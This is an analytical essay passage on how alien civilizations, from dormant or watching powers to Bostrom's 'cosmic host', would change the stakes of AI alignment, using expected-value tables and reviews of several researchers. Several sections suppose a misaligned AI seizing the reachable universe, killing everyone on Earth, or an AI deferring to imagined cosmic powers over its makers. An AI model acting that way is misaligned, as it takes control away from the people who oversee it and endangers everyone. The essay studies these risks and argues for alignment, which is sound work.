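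If alignment is hard for humans, it is probably hard for other civilizations too, because the technical problem and the pressure to rush may be much the same everywhere. Riché's contests imply that those who build advanced AI will usually have got there by outcompeting others. If that competition makes humans careless, it should have the same effect on aliens.

Careless civilizations should get only a tiny bit more of the universe by starting to expand sooner. In Olson's example of a rival expanding at three quarters of the speed of light, Earth lost only about one part in 9 million of its share by starting a century later, so a civilization that takes an extra century to align its AI loses almost none of its share.

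Soares is pessimistic about humanity's chances but guesses that only about a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He suggests that some species might be smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated, and that a hive-minded species might not need to rush. He gives a humanity that never built superintelligence a 50% chance of eventually being overwhelmed by evolved aliens, a 30% chance of being overwhelmed by misaligned AI that aliens built, and a 20% chance of keeping control. So even on his relatively hopeful view of aliens, misaligned AI would be responsible for three eighths of the takeovers.

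The table shows how much this matters, assuming that misaligned AI is worth 0, the replacement fraction is 64%, and something from Earth will expand if we survive.

| Our chance of alignment | Aliens' chance | Value of an aligned alien civilization (g) | Value of our share if we go extinct | Gain from surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.064 | 0.036 |
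| 10% | 67% | 1 | 0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.057 |

Someone who thinks alignment is hard for everyone should expect aliens to be poor replacements for us. In the second row, aliens would recover only 6.4% of the value of our share, mostly because nine in ten civilizations that arrived would be misaligned AIs. It would be a mistake to give up on humanity as likely to fail at alignment while assuming that whoever comes next has succeeded.

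Our survival makes the distant future worse only in the third row, where aliens are much better than us at alignment and want things that are good by our standards. With these chances of success, our survival improves the distant future whenever g is below about 0.23. Soares's value for g is far lower, so he can be very pessimistic about human alignment without thinking that the universe would be better off if we went extinct.

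The difficulty of alignment also affects how useful it is to stop a misaligned AI from expanding. If every civilization has the same chance q of success, and g is 1, the expected gain is

(1 − q) × 0.64 × q

The first factor is the chance that our own AI is misaligned, and the rest is the value of what would replace it. Their product is 0.16 if q is 50%, but only about 0.06 if q is 10% or 90%. It is lower at both extremes because few good civilizations will exist to benefit from the safeguard if alignment is very hard, and we probably won't need the safeguard if alignment is easy.

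Riché also raises the possibility that aliens make decisions in much the way we do. If so, our choosing to work on alignment is evidence that they choose to as well, even if they aren't exact copies of us. Someone who counts this kind of evidence would also credit alignment work with better outcomes in alien territory. But even if alignment is equally hard for everyone, it doesn't follow that everyone puts in similar effort, and only a connection between their efforts and ours would make our own more important.

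### Is a misaligned AI one more alien?

If we would be fairly content for a random alien civilization to inherit our galaxies, perhaps we should feel the same about an AI we failed to align. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered which misaligned AIs would be good successors, by which he meant that handing them control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

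If an empty universe is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction is worth 0.9 when nobody would replace us. A good successor must be worth at least as much as that gamble. If aliens would replace us after extinction and make our share of the universe worth 0.32, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.32, so the standard rises slightly, to 0.932.

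Many people feel that we should be happy for AI to flourish in its own way, as we are for our children. Christiano replies that a corporation is an equally accurate comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some strange goal that developed from profit. He also warns against confusing an AI's welfare with the value of its goals, since a conscious AI may deserve kind treatment even if what it wants to do with the galaxies is worthless. We may also soon be able to build AI that is very good at attracting sympathy, whether or not it deserves any.

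Christiano does think some misaligned AIs would be good successors. To show this, he describes a deliberately far-fetched plan:

1. A civilization that doesn't trust itself to align AI simulates evolution until intelligent life appears.
2. It checks whether the simulated people would be willing to hand over their own world in the same way.
3. If they would, it shows them the real world and gives them control.

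If every cooperative civilization did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to accept a 10% risk of extinction. The check prevents selfish civilizations from gaining a second world while keeping their own. If only one civilization in ten passed, the designers would have to run about ten simulations, so the plan would require ten times the resources.

Commenters doubted that the check would work. To find out whether the simulated people would hand over control, you might have to simulate them simulating someone else, and so on. Otherwise, you would have to predict alien politics from incomplete evidence, which could be as hard as alignment.

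The plan shows that a lack of deliberate alignment doesn't by itself make an AI worthless. But the successors in the example are good because they came from roughly the same process as we did, and AI trained by machine learning does not. Riché and Soares agree on this point, though they disagree about almost everything else to do with aliens. Riché excluded misaligned AI from the comparison between humans and aliens, and considers releasing it strongly negative. Soares expects evolved minds to have much more in common with us than with AI built by anything like current methods.

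*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply to Christiano, is more optimistic about AI. It argues that many people dismiss AI-controlled futures because they assume AI will have alien or random preferences without extraordinary efforts at alignment. They picture a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. If AI's preferences are less strange than that, the future it creates could have considerable utilitarian value.

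That is a fair criticism of the stereotype, but it doesn't show that AI would use space as well as humans would. A critic commenting on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects that people who want vast amounts of computing power will mostly be those who have thought hard about their values, and that such thinking tends to make people more altruistic. The critic also expects that most future beings won't exist for the sake of economic production. If so, we could learn little about the total value of an AI's future from the minds it created as workers.

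Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would estimate that finding good successors could recover 25% of the value we would lose by building misaligned AI. He thought further work could lower the estimate to 0% or raise it above 90%. Another forum commenter guesses that humans in general would achieve about two thirds of what the commenter values and misaligned AI about one ninth, which makes misaligned AI a sixth as good as human control.

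If a misaligned AI is worth 0.25 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the stakes of alignment fall from 1 to 0.75 per unit of volume. Misaligned expansion is then better than extinction unless aliens are worth more than 0.39 (0.25 divided by 0.64). Considering only distant space, someone who values AI successors highly and aliens little should therefore prefer a misaligned AI to extinction. Christiano still strongly favours aligned AI, because it leaves people free to reconsider, which they could not do after handing over control.

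### Fighting the neighbours

So far we have assumed that each civilization uses its own share of space and leaves the others alone. Civilizations that meet might instead fight or trade. Finnveden estimates that about 1.7% of the reachable universe is space that Earth's civilization would reach and that only one other civilization would ever reach if Earth's did not exist. That is more than a third the size of our expected share.

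Writers disagree about how likely war is. Finnveden describes Phil Torres as thinking that most civilizations would attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. Soares expects little serious fighting between aliens and humans with aligned AI, because both sides would have reached the limits of technology, so neither could easily destroy the other, and both would get more of what they want by negotiating.

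The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a simple model to show how war could affect which universe we should plan for. In the model, there is some chance that every civilization keeps to its own territory. Otherwise, they all fight for everything, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the space it holds. The winner gets as much space as it could have reached alone, and the others get nothing.

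Suppose 40 civilizations each hold 1 unit of space, and none could have reached more than 10 units even without rivals. If they keep the peace, each has 1 unit. If they fight, each has a 1 in 40 chance of winning 10 units, or 0.25 units on average. War wastes three quarters of the space because the winner can reach only 10 of the 40 units.

In a universe with a single civilization, by contrast, that civilization holds 10 units and has nobody to fight. Someone who values total good and counts the choices of all their copies, as in anthropic decision theory, gives the crowded universe a weight of 40 if there is peace and the solitary one a weight of 10. If war is certain, both have a weight of 10, and this person should plan for whichever universe seemed more likely to begin with. In the Center's full model, they should plan for solitude only if conflict is very likely.

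The model leaves out any suffering the war causes. It also leaves out the possibility that civilizations negotiate a settlement, so its all-or-nothing war is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### Trading with them

Trade can make a crowded universe more important. Finnveden gives the example of a civilization that experiments on minds without caring about their pain. We might offer it resources in exchange for using the future equivalent of anaesthetic. This could require very little of the other civilization and be worth a great deal to us, so we might do more good by trading those resources than by using them at home.

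The Center on Long-Term Risk models this for someone who wants to raise the average quality of life. A civilization gives up resources that could have improved one life by one unit, and in return another civilization improves x lives by the same amount. It accepts only trades where x is greater than 1. The share of possible trades with a return above x is

e^(−kx)

so a smaller k means better opportunities. If k is 1, about 37% of trades are worth making and 14% return at least twice what they cost. If k is 0.1, those figures rise to 90% and 82%.

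Without trade, a person with these values should mostly plan for humanity being alone. The Center's middle prior gives 89% of the decision weight to universes in which no other expanding civilization appears in a volume the size of the observable universe. For the remaining 11% to carry equal weight, trade would have to let each civilization achieve about eight times as much with its resources. In the model, trades worth making have an average return of 2 if k is 1, and 11 if k is 0.1. So large gains from trade could reverse the conclusion if k is close to 0.1 and a civilization can spend most of its resources on such trades, but modest gains could not.

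No one knows what k would be. High returns require civilizations to want very different things, so that each can do, with few resources, what the other values highly. Each must also be able to check that the other keeps its promises, perhaps across billions of light years.

### Do these dealings add to the stakes?

Trade would let an aligned AI do good outside its own territory, which the formula for the stakes leaves out. Suppose our share is 5% of the reachable universe, aligned AI is worth 1 per unit of volume, and misaligned AI is worth 0. The stakes are then 0.05. If aligned AI spends a tenth of its resources on trades with an average return of 3, the stakes rise to

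0.05 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.06

That gain is useful but far too small to make up for sharing the universe. The average return on all our resources would have to be 20 to bring the stakes back to 1.

A misaligned AI could trade too. Civilizations that care about suffering might offer it something in return for not creating any, or for setting aside some of its space for good lives. This would make a misaligned future better and so reduce the stakes of alignment. The commenter who rated misaligned AI at a sixth of the value of human control, before counting trade, thought perhaps half of its total value might come from trade, which would raise it to a third. If trade added nothing to the value of human control, the stakes would fall from five sixths of that value to two thirds. Trade could therefore raise or lower the stakes, depending on whether good civilizations are more often buyers or sellers.

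Conflict lowers the stakes by reducing the space that AI from Earth can expect to keep, but it also adds a separate reason to care about how people design AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this the most important practical use of its results, because an AI's values, way of making decisions and early commitments may all become permanent. An AI that fully shared our values could still ruin the future by committing too soon to a threat it later had to carry out. Preventing this is a different problem from alignment in the sense of giving AI the right goals, though the same people might work on both.

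Some researchers think civilizations could bargain without ever meeting, if each could predict what the other would do and act accordingly. This is called acausal trade. One commenter guessed that it might bring gains worth 10% as much as our universe, and that civilizations would extort no more than about 5% of usable resources from one another, but was wildly uncertain about both numbers. Another commenter argued that most of a civilization's good or bad effects might come from its influence on places it can never reach, because our universe is a small part of everything that exists. If so, the stakes of alignment could be much larger than any estimate based on the reachable universe.

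The first commenter replied that being small limits our influence as well as our direct importance, since distant civilizations would bargain with us only to the extent that they cared about what happens here. In any case, these partners would lie beyond the reachable universe, and we can infer little about how many exist there from our failure to see aliens nearby. Acausal trade could therefore add to the stakes even if no other civilization ever comes within reach of ours.

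## If advanced civilizations exist but stay quiet

Other civilizations might also be within our reach but unnoticed. Hanson and colleagues call aliens loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold. Quiet aliens, according to the definition quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, fail to do at least one of these things. The term therefore covers a species that died out on its home planet, a galaxy full of dormant machines, and a hidden power that has watched Earth for a million years. The stakes of alignment in each case depend on how much of the cosmic endowment the aliens leave open and whether they would stop an AI from taking what is left.

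### Civilizations that stay at home

Civilizations that died out or never left their own star leave the endowment almost intact, and there could be many of them. In the simulated universe that the Center on Long-Term Risk found to fit best under SIA, only 2.5% of civilizations at our stage expand. The others number about 273,000 in each volume the size of the observable universe. If they arise evenly throughout space, about a dozen would appear in the region that AI from Earth would control. (These don't include civilizations whose own AI destroyed them and then spread, because the Center counts those as expanding.)

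Such neighbours leave V unchanged, so the stakes of alignment are still V × (a − m), apart from what happens to the neighbours. A misaligned AI might take their planets apart for materials. An aligned AI could leave each of the dozen a galaxy and still keep more than 99.9999% of its 20 million galaxies. The neighbours add very little to the stakes for someone who values lives in proportion to their number, but they matter much more to someone who thinks every intelligent species is irreplaceable.

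### Civilizations that are waiting

Other civilizations may have claimed their space long ago and then gone dormant. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot seasons. On this view, old civilizations are waiting for the universe to cool because computation will then take less energy.

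The argument starts from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information uses up at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Some kinds of computation avoid erasing anything, but every computer must eventually clear memory and correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

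A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore expand early to secure matter, then use very little of it. It wouldn't need to put out the stars, because a typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light. It might try to stop the heaviest stars from forming, since they collapse into black holes and lock up useful matter, so astronomers could look for galaxies with unusually few heavy blue stars.

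Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that a civilization gains nothing by waiting at present. A computer can transfer its disorder to any physical system that isn't yet fully disordered, instead of to the background radiation. Erasing one bit of error this way uses up one bit of order in that system, whatever the temperature of space. Sandberg and his co-authors had allowed that ordered systems could be used for this, but expected that a civilization would have to do work to create them unless it found them ready-made. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel answer that today's universe is already full of them. This removes the main reason for sleeping through the present era, so aestivation is a weak explanation for the empty sky.

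If sleeping civilizations do exist, their effect on the stakes of alignment depends on whether they left guards. Sandberg and colleagues expect that they would, because latecomers could otherwise take everything. The guards might forbid young civilizations to launch self-replicating probes, which would shrink V to whatever the guards allow.

If the sleeping civilizations left their space unguarded, a misaligned AI could take it. Suppose, as before, that each unit of space is worth 1 if aligned AI controls it, 0.5 if aliens do and 0 if misaligned AI does. The sleepers' space would end up worth 0.5 if an aligned AI respected their claim, and 0 if a misaligned AI took it. The difference is 0.5 per unit, compared with 1 for space that nobody else would use, and the loss would be another civilization's future instead of ours.

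If Bennett and his co-authors are wrong about waiting, confinement might matter less than it seems. A civilization that kept only the Earth and waited could do more computation than most estimates assume for the entire reachable universe. The stakes of alignment could then be enormous even if V were reduced to one planet, as long as the guards let us keep it.

### Expansion too faint to see

A civilization could also spread without sleeping or using much energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years. A civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the 10,000 or so nearest star systems in 10,000 years. If each probe then built two or three more from local materials,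 there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

According to the paper, AI would probably run such a program cautiously. The probes would hibernate for long periods, limit their own copying and avoid living planets. They would serve as archives and observatories, which wouldn't require dismantling planets or enclosing stars.

Probes like these barely reduce V. Even a billion of them would weigh only 10 million tonnes, and most of the Milky Way's stars would have none. They matter to the stakes only if their makers claim the surrounding space and would defend it. A misaligned AI could still do considerable harm, since it might destroy archives that were the last trace of another world.

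The paper itself concludes that no old civilization with this ability arose close enough to reach us, since the probes take so few resources that at least one would have sent them here. That is plausible, but the evidence against nearby probes is still limited. Telescope searches have ruled out civilizations that use most of their galaxy's starlight, while the search for small, inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids has hardly begun.

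### Watchers who might step in

Some quiet civilizations might take an active interest in us. Vinding (2024), in *Silent cosmic rulers*, describes aliens who expand widely without visibly changing the regions they occupy. They let new life arise there but prevent young civilizations from becoming powerful enough to rival them.

Advanced civilizations could be staying quiet to study younger ones. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding (2023) suggests that an old civilization would expect to meet others as advanced as itself one day, and would want to know what they might be like. Young civilizations would be the best available sample, and revealing itself to them would make them less representative.

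Vinding gives a 10% chance that some advanced civilization could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that it would then keep a presence near Earth. Together these give a 1% chance that aliens are here, before looking at the evidence. If they were here, Vinding thinks there is a 10% chance that they would leave no trace, so finding no trace lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. Vinding suspects that some UFO sightings are truly unusual. By the same method, that would raise the estimate to about 17%, but only if the sightings resist ordinary explanation, which sceptics dispute.

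In another essay, from *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Vinding asks us to imagine that probes from Earth will someday study a thousand civilizations at our present stage. Few people find that absurd. Yet 1,000 of the 1,001 civilizations in this story are being watched, so we should think we are more likely to be one of them than the one watching. This is a good reason not to dismiss the idea that we are being watched as absurd. But the argument only compares two positions within the story, and gives no reason to think that any civilization sends such probes.

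A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* objects that powerful beings who hide from us are just angels and demons under another name. This is a real weakness, because beings who can hide perfectly are consistent with anything we might observe. Vinding's estimate falls only tenfold when we find no trace of them, and further searches could not lower it much if the remaining possibility is perfect concealment.

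Civilizations might also hide out of fear. According to the dark forest hypothesis, they all stay silent because any that is noticed risks being destroyed. The economist Naudé draws on this hypothesis to recommend faster AI development as a precaution. But getting AI a few decades sooner would help little against a civilization millions of years ahead of us, and rushing could make misaligned AI more likely.

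### Would oversight make alignment less important?

If another civilization would stop a misaligned AI from spreading, alignment may matter less, depending on how that civilization would treat an aligned AI. The table uses the same values as before for one unit of space that AI from Earth would otherwise claim.

| What the hidden power does | Result if our AI is aligned | Result if our AI is misaligned | Stakes of alignment |
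|---|---|---|---|
| Does not interfere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops both and uses the space | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stops both and leaves the space empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops only misaligned AI and uses the space | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stops only misaligned AI and leaves the space empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A hidden civilization that controls expansion into distant space removes the stakes of alignment there only if it treats aligned and misaligned AI alike. If it allows only aligned AI to expand, we need alignment to reach that space. But it would probably judge AIs by its own standards. A civilization worried about rivals would care whether an AI threatened it, not whether the AI's makers approved of its goals.

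Effective oversight would keep a misaligned AI from reaching anyone beyond Earth, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people on Earth. Watchers who wanted to observe our natural development might let an AI kill everyone and step in only when it tried to leave. Vinding suggests that watchers might instead prefer to prevent our self-destruction, because civilizations that survive are a better guide to the ones they will meet later. History gives little evidence either way. If there were watchers, they allowed the Black Death and two world wars, but none of those came close to ending the species.

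Alignment can therefore remain urgent for people alive now even if it makes no difference to other galaxies. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 20% chance of misaligned AI and a 3% chance of extinction from other causes, and that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Reducing the AI risk by a tenth would save an expected 2% of the present population, while reducing the other risks by a tenth would save 0.3%. Alignment is still about seven times as valuable by this comparison, which doesn't depend on what happens in space.

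Vinding argues that if nearby aliens have already settled how the long-term future will go, more of the good we can do lies in the short term, including for nonhuman beings.

### How much should we plan for hidden powers?

Finnveden argues that possibilities like this hardly affect how much good we should expect to do, if we thought them unlikely to begin with. Our choices make little difference in worlds where hidden powers control the reachable universe, so those worlds should count for little in our decisions. If the probability of watchers who stop everything is 0.1%, Vinding's figure, allowing for them lowers the expected stakes from 1 to 0.999.

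This reply must account for the many additional civilizations like ours that watchers would leave room for. Suppose a region contains a million units of space. If nobody is watching, ten civilizations reach our stage, and each later controls 10,000 units. If old powers hold the whole region, ten million civilizations reach our stage, but each can influence only what the powers do with 0.01 units. The total is 100,000 units in both cases.

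SIA would turn a 0.1% chance of watchers into odds of about a thousand to one that we are being watched. But as with a late filter, each civilization's smaller influence cancels out their larger number, so the watched world gets only a thousandth as much decision weight as the unwatched one. Giving each civilization more influence would make little difference, because together they can't affect more than the million units that exist. Even at that limit, the watched world would get only about 1% as much weight as the unwatched one.

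Finnveden's reply fails for someone who thinks hidden powers are likely even before considering copies. If they put the probability at 50%, for instance, the expected stakes fall by half. As with a late filter, the reply also fails for benefits to people alive today, because the watched world has a million times as many generations like ours.

Vinding raises another doubt, which is that humans may never control much of the universe, whereas advanced aliens nearby, if they exist, are already an expanding species. Perhaps we should therefore focus on influencing them. If a civilization from Earth has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of expanding when nobody interferes, a 0.1% chance that such aliens are watching us starts to look important. But for the two cases to matter equally, we would have to determine what the aliens do with a tenth as much space as we might have controlled ourselves.

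It is hard to see how we could have that much influence. Vinding suggests that our behaviour might change what the watchers expect of other civilizations. If we seem willing to cooperate, they may prepare a little less for war. Yet Vinding isn't sure that this would be good, since distant aliens might be much worse than the ones nearby, who might need to defeat them. Until we know what influence would be good, the chance to influence watchers is worth some research but is a poor reason to neglect alignment.

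### The cosmic host

Hidden powers might matter even if none of them is anywhere near Earth. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

1. There is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be distant civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or whoever is running the simulation if we live in one.
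2. The host may care what happens in places it doesn't directly control.
3. There may be cosmic norms, which the host's members support much as countries support international law.
4. We would have both moral and practical reasons to respect those norms.
5. So we should design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates with others and doesn't push its own goals too hard.

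The first premise is the easiest to accept, because an infinite universe would make it true. It hardly depends on the Fermi observation, which covers only our own neighbourhood. In support of the second, Bostrom suggests that the host might be benevolent, or that its members might predict our behaviour and treat one another differently as a result.

The third premise is much less certain. Advanced civilizations might converge on similar values, or find it worthwhile to cooperate by predicting each other's choices. But Bostrom also allows that the host might consist of beings working against one another, in which case there may be no shared norms to follow.

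Bostrom supports the fourth by comparing us to a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment on a train. If all the others want the window open, that passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it. The practical reason is that the host may control things we care about elsewhere, and may make its treatment of them depend on what we do here.

This changes the aim of alignment. An AI that does exactly what its makers want could still be a bad cosmic citizen if they want to take as much as possible for humanity, while an AI with goals they would reject could be a good one if it were modest and cooperative. Bostrom thinks it might be technically easier to give an AI goals that limited resources can satisfy than to align it fully with human wishes.

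The stakes change too, because the host's response would add to or subtract from the difference in outcomes between aligned and misaligned AI. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI that shared human values might be fairly easy to satisfy. If alignment failures usually produce AIs with competing, unlimited appetites, the host should want us to succeed. But if failures everywhere produce AIs with the same goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, it might prefer us to fail.

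The host might also care about when we build superintelligence, but Bostrom thinks a delay matters little to it unless the delay makes it more likely that we never do. A six-month worldwide ban would carry more of that risk than a leading developer's pause of the same length to check its safety measures, because the ban might become permanent while the pause would end as competitors caught up. Bostrom leaves open whether the host would like AI more if it were built later.

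One objection is that we have no idea what the norms are. For every possible host that wants us to build superintelligence, we can imagine another that wants us not to. Bostrom recommends considering how observers with different origins might see things, and accepts that our own moral thinking may be the only evidence we have. That supports humility, but it gives an AI developer very little guidance.

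We could instead build an aligned AI and let it work out whether there are cosmic norms, since it would be better at this than we are. Bostrom replies that the AI might discover the norms and not care about them. It might also learn enough about its position to know that it could ignore them safely, whereas we have a reason to be cautious because we don't know whether we could. This is a good argument for building an AI that is willing to consider others' interests, which many people would want from an aligned AI anyway.

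Deference also carries a risk. Bostrom says that an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. The same AI might end humanity if it reached a similar conclusion about us. Its makers could not check its reasoning about beings nobody has observed. By the definition used here, such an AI would be misaligned.

An aligned AI can act on Bostrom's concern more safely by being ready to share with any civilization it meets, which gives up nothing if there isn't one. Giving up 1% of the galaxies in advance, to avoid provoking a hidden power, loses 1% of the value of an aligned future if value is proportional to space. If there is only a 0.1% chance that such a power is nearby, the concession can save at most about 0.1% of that value.
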